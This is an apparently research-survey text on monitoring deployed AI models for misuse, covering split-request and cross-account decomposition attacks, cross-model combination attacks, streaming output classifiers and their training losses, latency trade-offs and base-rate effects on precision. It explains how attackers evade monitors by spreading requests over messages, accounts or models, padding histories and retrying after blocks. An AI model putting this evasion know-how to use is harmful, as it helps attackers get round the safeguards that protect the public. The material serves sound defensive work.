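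When the user is an attacker, though, an automatic stop at message 14 prevents the harm just as well as one at message 25. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags from three monitors. Eighteen fell on preparation for the attack, such as drafting a deceptive email or searching for someone's passwords. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, where the benchmark had placed its label too late. The remaining flag was a mistake, raised when an agent read the user's own mailbox. So most early flags in the sample were based on real evidence, though it might not convince a reviewer.

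Much of the poor timing also comes from flags that landed one message before the window. The window always opens with a message from the agent, but this monitor rated the user's messages too, and it often flagged the request just before the agent agreed to it. When the researchers counted only its scores on the agent's messages, the share of first flags in the window rose from 17% to 41%, close to the 43% for the monitor that rated actions. An operator would probably prefer the earlier flag.

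The timing figures in the table are also optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same conversations they tested on. They repeated the analysis 500 times with thresholds chosen on separate harmless conversations. On average, the first flag then fell in the window in 36% of attacks for the monitor that read extracted quotes, 33% for the single-message monitor, 26% for the whole-conversation monitor that rated actions, and 3.5% for the one that rated intent. Detection rates hardly changed. Reading the whole conversation clearly helps a monitor detect split requests, but these results do not show that it improves the timing.

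A 10% false-positive rate is also generous. At 2%, five of the six combinations of the three main monitors and the two kinds of attack had no usable threshold.

### Flags on conversations the model refused

When a harmful request is split into parts, the agent may realize partway through what they add up to and refuse to continue. To test how monitors handle this, Pramod and colleagues copied 548 of the harmful conversations up to a chosen point and replaced the agent's next step with a refusal. In one version, the refusal replaced the agent's first harmful act, so the agent did nothing harmful.

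The monitor that rated overall intent flagged 95% of these conversations on Gemma 4, and between 82% and 99% on the nine models where it had a usable threshold. It gave the refusal message an average score of 9.3 out of 10. A refusal usually states the concern, for example that the requests appear to be part of a fraud, and a monitor rating the user's intent can treat that statement as confirmation.

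Rating the agent's actions solved only part of the problem. This monitor gave the refusal the lowest possible score, but it had already flagged 47% of the conversations that ended in refusal during the preparation before it. It ranked conversations better than that figure suggests, with an AUROC of 0.83 for separating harmful conversations from their refused copies. The threshold that suited ordinary traffic was too low for conversations that came close to harm and stopped.

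A flag after a refusal prevents nothing and takes up reviewers' time. It may still be useful, because the user did ask for help with something harmful and may try again elsewhere. An operator could use such flags to decide which accounts to review, and block immediately only when the agent's actions are flagged.

### The price of rereading

A monitor that rereads the conversation at every message has much more to process than one that reads each message once. If a conversation has N messages of ℓ tokens each, the total is

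ℓ(1 + 2 + … + N) = ℓN(N + 1)/2

compared with ℓN for a single pass. For a conversation of 30 messages, about the average length of the benchmark's split-request attacks before the researchers inserted harmless material, rereading multiplies the work by 15.5. Checking only after the agent's messages reduces the number of readings, but the total still grows roughly with the square of the length.

A small model can do some of this monitoring. A Qwen model with 2 billion parameters reached an AUROC of 0.94 when it rated the intent of split-request conversations. Making a 27-billion-parameter Qwen monitor reason at length multiplied the amount of text it wrote by 38 to 113 and slightly lowered the AUROC for all four prompts tested. On Gemma 4, long reasoning brought small gains with a similar increase in text.

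Giving a monitor more history does not always improve it, either. The monitor in the last row of the table uses one model call to pick out suspicious quotes and another to judge them without the rest of the conversation. Pramod and colleagues adapted it from research which found that monitors often do better when they see less. In their own tests, it did about as well on detection as the whole-conversation monitors and had the best timing on split requests. But it needs two calls for each of the agent's messages, and the first still has to read the whole conversation.

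### Review across a user's sessions

A user can also spread the parts over days and start a new conversation for each. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) studied how an operator might review one account's requests across sessions. They took biology questions that well-protected models refuse, divided them into parts, and compared the parts with those of questions that models answer freely. Llama Guard 3, scoring one part at a time, had an AUROC of 0.60. After training on examples of this kind, it reached 0.76, compared with 0.89 for jailbreak prompts.

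The simplest review gives a model as many of the user's most recent requests as it can read at once. This worked when about half of an attacker's requests were harmful. An attacker can defeat it by sending enough harmless requests to push the earlier harmful ones past that limit.

Brown and colleagues therefore kept the 30 most suspicious requests from each user's history, however old, and had a model judge them together. They tested this on simulated users with 10 to 400 past requests. The AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller Llama Guard, so the benefit depends on a model that can work out what the requests have in common.

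Adding harmless requests still raised the false-positive rate considerably. A longer history gives an honest user more chances to look suspicious. The method also scores each request alone when choosing which to keep. If a guard model finds nothing wrong with any part of an attack, as usually happened with DecompBench, the important requests may not be among the 30 kept.

Comparing many users can reveal patterns that one user's history does not. Brown and colleagues cite an OpenAI report about people who used false identities to get remote jobs. These people asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, which genuine applicants also want. One applicant's whole history might show only a job search, so the defenders had to look at many users' activity together to recognize the scheme.

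Such reviews reduce users' privacy because the operator has to store what people ask, connect it to a lasting identity, and let a model or an employee search it. Keeping only 30 requests per person reduces the stored text, but those 30 are likely to include the ones a user would least want kept, such as questions about drugs or violence at home. Mistakes also do more harm than they would when checking a single message. In the design by Brown and colleagues, a flagged user loses access to all further answers.

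### Parts spread over several accounts

Reviewing an account's history does not help if the attacker sends each part of a harmful project from a different account. *TwinGate* (2026) describes a monitor for this situation that has no access to user names, session records or network addresses. It compares each new request with earlier requests from all users and looks for ones that serve the same purpose.

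Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) express this as an impossibility result in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. If three accounts each request one part of a three-part attack, one attacker may control all three and combine the answers, or three strangers may each have an honest use for one part. The operator's records are identical in both cases, so any monitor that relies on them must respond the same way. As with dual-use requests, reading the replies does not help.

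The cost of stopping such attacks follows from a short argument. Suppose that for each request the attacker makes for part i, honest users make cᵢ requests for the same thing, and nothing in the records distinguishes them. The monitor then has to block every request for part i with the same probability, bᵢ. Blocking any one part stops the attack, so the chance of stopping it is at most the sum of the bᵢ. If d is the smallest of the cᵢ, the expected number of honest requests blocked is

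Σ cᵢbᵢ ≥ d · Σ bᵢ

A monitor that blocks an average of B honest requests per attack can therefore stop at most a share B/d of attacks:

attack success ≥ 1 − B/d

If 20 honest users request even the least popular part, and the operator will accept one blocked honest request per attack, at least 95% of attacks succeed. A monitor can reach this limit by blocking only requests for the least popular part.

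The result depends on the attacker's requests looking like everyone else's. If honest users who need a certain part have established accounts and the attacker uses a new one, a monitor can block requests for that part from new accounts. In a calculation from Sun and colleagues that assumed perfect knowledge of what each request provided, this rule stopped every attack while blocking only 0.8% of honest requests for the same parts. When honest users also had new accounts, the share of honest requests blocked rose to 17.5%.

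Even in the favorable case, attacks often succeed when attackers can try again. When at most 1% of honest requests could be blocked, attacks succeeded 37% of the time with two attempts at each part and 92% with sixteen. Attackers can see from each block that an attempt failed, but the operator can't tell from it whether the blocked user was an attacker.

Sun and colleagues also tested ten policies, including no defense, on 91 programming tasks and 11,393 honest requests for the same pieces of code. They required each policy to block at most 1% of those honest requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated traffic. The best practical policy that met both limits, an adaptation of the sequential monitor by Chen and colleagues, let 97.6% of attacks through on the first attempt. *TwinGate* could meet both limits only by blocking nothing.

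Better understanding of the requests would not have solved the problem. One policy used a perfect list of which piece of code each request would provide. With a single record for all users, it stopped every attack but blocked 22% of the matching honest requests. With a separate record for each account, it never stopped an attacker who used a new account for every piece.

Real traffic may be easier or harder to protect than these tests suggest. The researchers generated the honest requests to match the attacks, and they acknowledge that public data does not show how often such matches occur. Attacks are easier to stop when fewer honest requests resemble their parts. In a second group of tasks, with only one honest request for every attack request, the adapted sequential monitor reduced the attack success rate to 40% on the first attempt, but the rate rose to 84% when attackers had five attempts.

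An operator can make it harder to spread an attack over many identities by linking accounts through payment details or proof of identity, or by making new accounts expensive. These measures also exclude some people who lack the documents or money, and end anonymous use for others.

### Parts spread over several companies

An attacker can also divide the work between models from different developers. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) observed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that many harmful tasks combine a difficult harmless part with an easy harmful one. A capable model that is good at refusing harmful requests will do the difficult part, and a weaker model that rarely refuses can do the harmful part.

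In one test, researchers tried to get working programs with a deliberate security flaw. They asked Claude 3 Opus for an ordinary secure program, then had Llama 2 70B add the flaw. This succeeded in 43% of 300 cases, as graded by GPT-4. Claude alone never succeeded, and Llama alone succeeded in at most 3.3% of cases, even when it worked in two steps. The success rate generally rose when a more capable model filled either role.

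These models are now old, but the method also worked on a later one. In the study by Brown and colleagues, GPT-5 correctly answered 1.3% of 50 harmful multiple-choice biology questions when asked directly. When a small open-weight model split up the questions, sent the parts to GPT-5 and combined the answers, the figure rose to 50.6%.

In the programming test, the company that runs the stronger model only has a record of someone asking for secure code. A monitor could read that user's entire history without finding anything harmful, because the harmful step took place on the weaker model, which the user may be running at home. If another company hosts the weaker model, the two companies could compare their users' conversations to look for connections, but that would expose many more people's private questions than a review by either company alone.

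## Checking text while it is being streamed

Chatbots usually stream their replies, showing words as the model generates them, because a long answer can take many seconds to finish. The harm in a reply may become clear only partway through. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reply that begins by calling poaching illegal and damaging to local communities, then offers a step-by-step guide. Checking the whole reply gives a monitor the best evidence, but by the time it flags the reply, the user may have the guide. Withdrawing the text is a poor remedy because the user may already have copied it, and a program that receives the stream can save it.

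### What waiting costs

An operator can hold the full reply until a check finishes, release it in checked chunks, or check every token as it appears. The same arithmetic applies to all three. Suppose each check covers n new tokens, the model takes time g to generate a token, and the check takes time r.

If the operator holds text back until the check clears it, the first token of a chunk has to wait for the rest of the chunk and then for the check:

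delay ≈ n·g + r

If the operator shows the text at once and harm begins with the first token of a chunk, the model finishes the chunk and keeps writing while the check runs:

tokens exposed ≈ n + r/g

If a model generates a token every 10 milliseconds and each 32-token chunk takes 50 milliseconds to check, holding text back until it is checked delays it by 32 × 10 + 50 = 370 milliseconds. Releasing text immediately exposes up to 32 + 50/10 = 37 tokens, or a sentence or two, before the check finishes. The table compares this with the other options for an 800-token reply.

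| Text covered by each check | Check time | Delay if text is held back | Tokens exposed if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reply, 800 tokens | 50 ms | 8,050 ms | 800 |
| Chunk of 32 tokens | 50 ms | 370 ms | 37 |
| Single token | 5 ms | 15 ms | 1 or 2 |

The delay and the exposure are the same period, measured in milliseconds and in tokens. A faster model shortens the delay but generates more tokens during each check. At 5 milliseconds per token, the delay for the 32-token chunk would fall to 210 milliseconds, but the exposure would rise to 42 tokens.

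The last row of the table assumes a faster check because a 50-millisecond check could not keep up with single tokens arriving every 10 milliseconds. A backlog builds up when r is greater than n·g, so a 50-millisecond check needs chunks of at least five tokens.

When the check keeps up with the model, holding back chunks delays the start of the reply but hardly slows the rest. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a buffer that releases one checked sentence while the model writes the next. They estimated the delay by replaying test replies averaging 160 tokens in 16 chunks, with each check taking 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model for every check added 576 milliseconds to the total reply time. Running the checks while the model kept writing added only 36 milliseconds at speeds from 20 to 160 tokens per second. At 320 tokens per second, the checks fell slightly behind and the added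 time rose to 102.5 milliseconds.

Those figures describe when the reply ends, so they leave out most of the wait for the first sentence. At 20 tokens per second, a ten-token chunk takes half a second to write before its check can begin.

Holding back each chunk until it has been checked doesn't guarantee that the released text is harmless. A sentence can pass its check and later turn out to be the first step of a harmful answer, and the operator cannot retract it once it has been sent.

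### Checking the request at the same time

The time to first token is how long a user waits between sending a request and seeing the reply begin. Sharma and colleagues require a practical safeguard to preserve this time and to support streaming. An input check that runs before the model starts adds its full running time to the wait. If the model needs 400 milliseconds to produce its first token and the check needs 150, the user waits 550 milliseconds.

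If an operator starts the main model and the check together, and shows nothing until both have finished, the user waits only for the slower one. In this example, that is 400 milliseconds, so the check adds no delay. If the check took 600 milliseconds, the user would wait 600. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes this arrangement for the streaming version of guard models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The request goes to the main model and the guard at the same time, and the surrounding software uses the guard's label to decide whether to interrupt.

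Holding back the first chunk of the reply gives the input check still more time. With the 32-token chunks above, the user would see the first text about 770 milliseconds after sending the request, so even a 600-millisecond input check would cause no further delay. Running the check while the model generates the reply wastes some computation, because the model starts answering requests that the check then blocks.

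### Why a classifier needs practice with unfinished text

Developers usually know only whether a complete reply is harmful, but a streaming classifier has to score the part of the reply written so far. A classifier trained only on complete replies does this badly. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter classifier this way, and it wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless replies when it read them whole and 36.8% when they ran it repeatedly as the text grew.

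Yu and colleagues found the same problem with published guard models. On their own test set, which includes the reasoning a model writes before its answer, three guards designed for complete replies flagged 45% to 59% of harmless replies at some point during streaming.

One reason streaming classifiers stop harmless replies is that they check each reply many times, and a single flag is enough to stop it. If a classifier wrongly flagged one token in 10,000, and its errors were independent, it would stop about 5% of harmless 500-token replies (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰). Errors on neighboring tokens tend to occur together, so the real figure would be lower.

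Missing context also causes mistakes. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes two common weaknesses of streaming guards to their inability to read ahead: they block sensitive but harmless text too often, and they become less reliable against jailbreaks. A guard can still use the text that came before. *PGuard* (2026) tested a guard built into the model it protects and found that versions that tracked how risk developed across the reply detected harmful replies better than a version that classified each position independently.

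### Learning from the final label

The output classifier that Anthropic published in January 2025 learned to predict the label of the complete reply from every prefix. Let y be 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one, and let pₖ be the classifier's estimate, after k tokens, of the probability that the full reply is harmful. For a reply of T tokens, the training loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

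L = λ · L_next + Σ BCE(y, pₖ), summed over k = 1 … T

BCE is binary cross-entropy, which equals −log pₖ for a harmful reply and −log(1 − pₖ) for a harmless one, so it heavily penalizes confident wrong estimates. L_next is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, which Sharma and colleagues included to keep training stable, and λ sets its weight.

This loss has an awkward effect on harmless openings. Suppose two training replies both begin "There are several things to consider", and one goes on to give dangerous instructions while the other gives gardening advice. The classifier must assign the same score p to the shared opening, at an average cost per token of

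−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

The loss is smallest at p = 0.5, so training pushes the opening's score halfway to certain harm even though the opening contains nothing harmful. A classifier that stopped replies at 0.5 would also block the gardening advice. More generally, the best score for an opening is the share of training replies with that opening that are harmful, which depends on how many harmful examples the developers included. Harmful replies are far rarer in real use than in the training data.

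Sharma and colleagues reduced the problem by training on the highest score so far instead of the current one:

pₖ = max over j ≤ k of σ(zⱼ)

Here zⱼ is the classifier's raw score at token j, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts it into a probability. This matches how streaming works, because a later low score cannot undo a stop.

It also penalizes a high score on an opening shared by a harmless and a harmful reply. In the harmless reply, the classifier is penalized for that high score at every later token, but in the harmful reply, it is penalized for a low score on the opening only until the harm appears. If the opening has 20 tokens, each reply has 200, and the classifier judges the rest perfectly, the best score for the opening is 20/(20 + 200), or about 0.09, instead of 0.5.

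Training on the maximum alone can be unstable because only the highest-scoring token affects the update. Sharma and colleagues therefore began with the individual scores and shifted gradually to the maximum over the first three-quarters of training.

### The softmax-weighted loss

Cunningham and colleagues addressed the same difficulty differently in 2026, when they trained activation probes, which add almost nothing to the cost of serving a model. They first averaged each raw score with those of the tokens just before it:

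z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / m

They used a window of m = 16 tokens. They then weighted each position by how harmful the probe currently considers it, using a formula called a softmax:

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ), summed over all positions s

L = Σ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), summed over all positions t

The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favor high scores. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1.

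Suppose a probe gives the first half of a harmful reply a smoothed score of −4, meaning almost certainly harmless, and the second half +4. A plain average over all positions would penalize the probe by about 2.0 for the low scores on the opening, even if the opening is harmless. With softmax weights, each position in the second half counts e⁸, or nearly 3,000, times as much as one in the first. The penalty for the opening falls to about 0.001, so the probe is free to score it as harmless.

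The weights have the opposite effect on false alarms. If one position in a harmless reply has a smoothed score of +4 and 99 others have −4, that position receives about 97% of the weight, and the loss is about 3.9. A plain average would give about 0.06. The larger penalty suits streaming, where one confident mistake cuts off the rest of the user's answer.

Smoothing prevents some of these mistakes. Averaging a single raw score of +12 with fifteen scores of −4 gives −3, which is still on the harmless side. In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, probes trained with both smoothing and softmax weights let through the fewest attacks, and probes trained with neither let through the most.

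Averaging slows the reaction to real harm. If the raw score jumps from −4 to +4 and stays there, the 16-token average takes nine tokens to rise above zero. The deployed probe uses a different running average that needs less memory, but any smoothing trades some speed for fewer false alarms.

### When the stop itself is late

Flagging harmful content in time doesn't help if the serving software keeps sending text. Sharma and colleagues found this fault in Anthropic's first prototype, where participants could receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged harmful content. The fault explained the only report that had seemed to succeed completely against the prototype.

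In the 32-token example, 128 extra tokens would increase the exposure from 37 tokens to 165. That is enough for several steps of a recipe, and an attacker could collect more with further requests. Sharma and colleagues concluded that testers should attack the deployment software as well as the classifier. A fault like this one could expose harmful text even if the classifier scored perfectly on stored replies.

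### Four streaming guards

The guards for which the best measurements are available differ in what they learn to detect in unfinished text.

Li and colleagues trained their Streaming Content Monitor, published in June 2025, to recognize individual harmful words. A language model first labeled each sentence of a reply. In the harmful sentences, the researchers marked the nouns, verbs, adjectives and other content words as harmful, but not words such as prepositions. They also trained the monitor on the label of the complete reply and added a term to the loss to keep its judgments of words and replies consistent.

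The streaming monitor stops a reply once it has flagged a set number of tokens. Raising this number from one to ten increased precision from about 84% to 98% on a test set where harmful replies are common, but reduced the detection rate from about 99% to 91%.

The streaming version of Qwen3Guard looks for the token at which a reply becomes unsafe. To find that token in the training data, the developers had several models continue each prefix of a reply. They marked a prefix as unsafe only if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a separate model, told not to guess what came next, also judged the prefix unsafe. The second condition is needed because some models continue even harmless text in a harmful way. In use, the guard treats a reply as unsafe only after flagging two tokens in a row.

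Deciding this early makes the filter somewhat less accurate. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the streaming version scores about two F1 points lower on average than the version that reads complete replies. F1 combines precision and detection rate on a scale up to 100.

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, argue that a guard should forecast harm instead of waiting for it. They define the value of a prefix as the average harmfulness of the replies it could grow into:

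V(request, prefix) = E[harm(request, prefix + continuation)]

Their guard, StreamGuard, learns from estimates of this average. For each selected prefix, four models each wrote four continuations, and an existing guard scored all 16. A sentence that is clearly leading up to dangerous instructions gets a high score before the instructions appear. A harmless opening gets a low score if most of its continuations are harmless, even if the reply it came from was harmful.

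This approach is closer to Anthropic's 2025 training loss than it may seem, because that loss also pushes the score of a repeated opening towards the average outcome of the texts that share it. But a long opening seldom occurs twice in a training set, so the classifier usually has only one outcome to learn from. Generating 16 continuations gives a better estimate of the average, though the estimate depends on which models write them.

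When Kavumba and colleagues used the score of the most harmful continuation instead of the average of all 16 scores, the guard stopped 95.1% of harmful replies on time, up from 92.6%, but its false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 6.8%.

SentGuard, published in June 2026, checks the reply at the end of each sentence. Yu and colleagues consider a single token too little text for a stable judgment. They made training examples by cutting replies off at sentence boundaries, more often around the first unsafe sentence. This training raised the share of harmful replies caught within two sentences from 61.3% to 88.7% on WildGuardTest, a public test set.

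| Guard | Test | Harmful replies caught | Harmless replies flagged | How early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor, 7B | Its developers' own data | 97.2% | 2.3% | After 18% of the tokens, on average |
| StreamGuard, 8B | 813 harmful replies; XSTest for false alarms | 95.1% | 4.5% | 92.6% by the end of the marked unsafe sentence |
| Qwen3Guard streaming, 8B | Same as StreamGuard | 92.1% | 4.6% | 89.9% by the end of the marked unsafe sentence |
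| SentGuard, 4B | Average of five test sets | 97.4% within six sentences | 7.4% | 90.5% within two sentences |
| Qwen3Guard streaming, 8B | Same as SentGuard | 88.0% within six sentences | 9.3% | 69.6% within two sentences |

The Streaming Content Monitor has the lowest false-positive rate in the table, but its developers tested it only on data collected and labeled in the same way as its training examples. Stopping a reply at 18% still means generating about 75 words of a typical harmful reply, since harmful replies in that dataset average about 416 words. The user will have read those 75 words unless the operator holds text back.

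Two of the tests include Qwen3Guard's streaming version, which makes it useful for comparison. StreamGuard missed 4.9% of the 813 harmful replies and Qwen3Guard missed 7.9%, a difference of about 24 replies. Their false-positive rates were practically equal, so StreamGuard did not catch more harmful replies by flagging more harmless ones.

SentGuard's lead over Qwen3Guard is larger, but SentGuard's developers made one of the five test sets. Without that set, SentGuard, the smaller model, still caught 90.7% of harmful replies within two sentences, compared with 77.8% for Qwen3Guard. Their false-positive rates were 8.1% and 8.5%, respectively.

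None of these tests provides much evidence about replies that become harmful late. In the set of 813, human annotators marked the sentence where each reply first became unsafe or controversial, and it was the first sentence in 91% of cases. A guard could do very well on that set by recognizing replies that are harmful from the start. SentGuard's test counts sentences from the beginning of the reply, not from where the harm begins, so its results can't show whether a flag came before or after the harmful part.

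Replies that include a model's reasoning give some idea of the harder case, because reasoning tends to be long and loosely organized. On SentGuard's test set, which contains such text, Qwen3Guard's streaming version caught 37% of harmful replies within two sentences and 91% within six. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the guard's first flag fell in the sentence marked as unsafe in about 86% of ordinary replies. When the text included reasoning, the guard detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in only 66.8% of cases. An operator who shows users the model's reasoning should therefore expect the guard to stop replies later, and has more reason to hold text back.

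Stopping a harmful reply early saves computation. SentGuard flagged harmful replies after checking 5% to 27% of the text, depending on the test set, so the main model generated an average of 64 to 451 fewer tokens per reply.

### Keeping pace with the model

A guard that checks every token has to work about as fast as the model writes. Kavumba and colleagues express this as the ratio of check time to token time, r/g. If the ratio is below 1, the decision on one token arrives before the next token is ready. Otherwise, the number of further tokens that reach the user before the decision is about

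max(0, ⌈r/g⌉ − 1)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

On Nvidia H100 chips, Llama 3 8B took an average of 9.8 milliseconds per token and Llama 3 70B took 99.2. Seven versions of StreamGuard, with between 0.3 and 8 billion parameters, took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per check on the same chips. The ratio of check time to token time was therefore between 0.24 and 0.97 for Llama 3 8B and between 0.02 and 0.10 for Llama 3 70B. A 50-millisecond check would have a ratio of 5.1 with Llama 3 8B, letting about five extra tokens through, and 0.5 with Llama 3 70B, letting no extra tokens through.

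All seven versions kept up with both models on average, but the largest had almost no time to spare with the 8B model. A busy server or a slow network could easily push the ratio above 1. Making the main model write faster also raises the ratio unless the guard speeds up too.

A low ratio means only that the guard decides quickly after reading a token. Convincing evidence may still take several sentences to appear, and requiring two flags in a row or averaging over 16 tokens delays the decision further.

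How a guard checks text also affects the ratio. A guard designed for complete replies has to reread the text so far at each check, so each check takes more computation as the text grows, as with a monitor that rereads a conversation. Qwen3Guard's streaming version keeps its earlier computations and processes only the new token, so its total running time grows almost in proportion to the length of the text.

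### Tool calls have to wait

The operator has to check each of an agent's tool calls before running it, which is a stricter rule than the agent's prose needs. If a check stops a written answer halfway, the user has only part of it, which may be of little use. But a payment or a file deletion takes effect all at once, and stopping the stream a moment later does not reverse it. In the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, the harm window closes with a call of this kind.

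Holding back a tool call adds much less delay than holding back prose. A model writes the call token by token, but the software normally cannot run it until the last token arrives. The n·g part of the delay therefore exists with or without a check, and the check adds only r. For example, a 40-token call at 10 milliseconds per token takes 400 milliseconds to write, and a 50-millisecond check raises the total to 450. The guard can also check the complete call, including the recipient and the amount, rather than just a prefix.

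The added time can become noticeable when an agent makes many calls. A 50-millisecond check on each of fifty calls adds 2.5 seconds to a task, which few users would mind. A monitor that takes two seconds to reread the whole conversation before each call adds 100 seconds. An operator might save time by letting calls that only read information run during the check. But these calls can also do harm, because a request for a web page can carry private data in the address, and the site's owner receives it as soon as the request is sent.

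## Base rates: what published error rates mean in real traffic

Every check on requests, replies or tool calls sometimes flags something harmless. Developers can measure how often this happens on a test set, but an operator also needs to know the precision, the share of flags that are correct. Precision depends on the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful. Test sets are often about half harmful, while real traffic is almost entirely harmless.

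### From error rates to precision

Write π for the base rate, d for a check's detection rate and f for its false-positive rate. Of N requests, πN are harmful, and the check flags dπN of them. The other (1 − π)N are harmless, and the check flags f(1 − π)N of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

*The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this calculation to software that monitors computer systems for break-ins. The same calculation works for a chatbot. The table shows the results for a million queries put through a check that detects 95% of harmful queries and flags 0.05% of harmless ones.

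| Per million queries | 1 in 100,000 harmful | 1 in 1,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries | 10 | 1,000 |
| Correct flags | about 10 | 950 |
| False flags | 500 | 500 |
| Precision | 1.9% | 66% |

The number of false flags is nearly the same in both columns because almost all the traffic is harmless in each case. At the lower base rate, even perfect detection would raise precision only to 2.0%, while cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its value would raise it to 16%. Axelsson likewise concluded that the false-positive rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector.

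People tend to overlook base rates, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. In Axelsson's medical example, a test is 99% accurate and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive still has less than a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who wrongly test positive outnumber the people who have the disease.

The term "false alarm rate" adds to the confusion. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, notes that Axelsson uses the term to mean the false-positive rate, and that people still lack a clear idea of how low that rate has to be. In the first column of the table, the false-positive rate is 0.05%, yet 98% of the alarms are false.

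A check with a precision of 1.9% can still be useful. A flag raises the chance that a query is harmful from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 54, and only one honest query in 2,000 triggers a flag. Many operators would accept that if flagged users only had to rephrase a question. If the operator closes an account after every flag, nearly all the users who lose their accounts will be innocent.

### How much real traffic is harmful

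Companies rarely publish their base rates, and the available figures vary enormously. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) uses real conversations between Taiwanese users and an experimental assistant. Automatic tools picked out 930 of 21,012 distinct prompts for human labeling, and the annotators judged 48 of those unsafe. That is 0.23% of the distinct prompts, or about 1 in 440. The true share may be higher, since nobody labeled the other prompts. "Unsafe" also covered vulgar sexual questions and hateful remarks, so requests for help with weapons are probably much rarer.

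In the dataset that Chu and colleagues built for training and testing, 7.18% of the prompts are unsafe. They describe this as close to the natural distribution, but a language model wrote 633 of the 1,302 unsafe prompts and another 621 came from an online forum, so the figure does not measure how often people send unsafe prompts to a chatbot. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict unethical behavior by a model, reports precision at an assumed base rate of 8%. The paper acknowledges that this is a rate of malicious user queries and only a proxy for how often models misbehave.

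The choice matters a great deal. At a base rate of 8%, the check in the table would have a precision of 99.4%.

An operator can at least put an upper limit on its own base rate. The share of traffic that a check flags is πd + (1 − π)f, which is never less than πd, so

π ≤ share flagged / d

Anthropic's exchange classifier refused 0.038% of production traffic. If it caught at least half of the harmful requests it was built to stop, those requests made up at most 0.076% of the traffic, or about 1 in 1,300.

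### Setting the threshold

The base rate should also affect where an operator sets the threshold. Suppose a check gives a request a score s. The likelihood ratio compares how common that score is among harmful and harmless requests:

LR(s) = P(s | harmful) / P(s | harmless)

A score that is 100 times as common among harmful requests has a likelihood ratio of 100. Let p be the probability that a request with this score is harmful. Bayes' theorem gives the odds:

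p / (1 − p) = π / (1 − π) × LR(s)

Passing the request has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false block. Blocking is cheaper when

LR(s) > (1 − π)/π × (cost of a false block / cost of a miss)

If one miss does as much harm as 1,000 false blocks and 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, the operator should block requests whose scores have a likelihood ratio above 100. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, the threshold falls to about 1. A threshold of 1 gives the largest gap between the detection rate and the false-positive rate, but it is the right choice only when the greater harm of a miss offsets the rarity of harmful requests. An operator may accept far more false blocks to prevent a catastrophic harm.

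Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma from statistics to show that ranking cases by likelihood ratio gives the fewest false blocks possible at any given miss rate. Combining several classifiers cannot improve on this with the same information.

An operator has to estimate likelihood ratios from labeled examples, because a guard model's score is usually neither a likelihood ratio nor the probability of harm in real traffic. Suppose developers train a classifier on data that is half harmful, and its scores are accurate for that mixture. A score of 0.99 then corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 99. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a request with that score has a 9% chance of being harmful, and at 1 in 100,000 it has a 0.1% chance. The assumption that the scores are accurate is also doubtful. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, found no clear evidence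 that the probabilities produced by guard models such as Llama Guard are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the text is unsafe.

Setting a threshold with a guaranteed miss rate takes many malicious examples. Ray had 23 models score 97 ordinary task instructions and 35 malicious ones, used half of the examples to set each threshold, and required a guaranteed miss rate of at most 5%. For every model, the resulting threshold blocked everything. The small sample is enough to explain this, because with 17 or 18 malicious examples the method cannot guarantee a miss rate below about 5.3%, however good the model is. A 10% guarantee was possible, but at that limit Gemma 2 9B blocked 78% of the ordinary tasks.

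The threshold rule also assumes that a block doesn't affect what happens next. But an agent may respond to a block by trying something else, so Ray's full rule includes a term for the consequences. In one experiment, an agent worked through 949 tasks in which attackers had planted instructions. Adding a check that blocked 78% of the agent's tool calls reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed for the user from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate comparison on 389 matched tasks, the check prevented 34 attacks. But 5 others succeeded only when it was running, and no one could have predicted those 5 from error rates measured on stored examples.

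### The price of catching one more attack

An operator can always catch more attacks by lowering the threshold. The newly flagged texts have a likelihood ratio close to the threshold, so the extra detection rate divided by the extra false-positive rate is about equal to that ratio. Each additional catch therefore costs

extra false blocks ≈ (1 − π)/π × 1/LR

| Likelihood ratio of the newly flagged texts | 1 in 1,000 harmful | 1 in 100,000 harmful |
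|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 false blocks per catch | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

The gibberish attack strings of 2023 had a very high likelihood ratio because honest users almost never type them. An attacker who copies the phrasing of ordinary users pushes the ratio towards 1. At a ratio of 1, false blocks outnumber catches by the same factor as honest users outnumber attackers.

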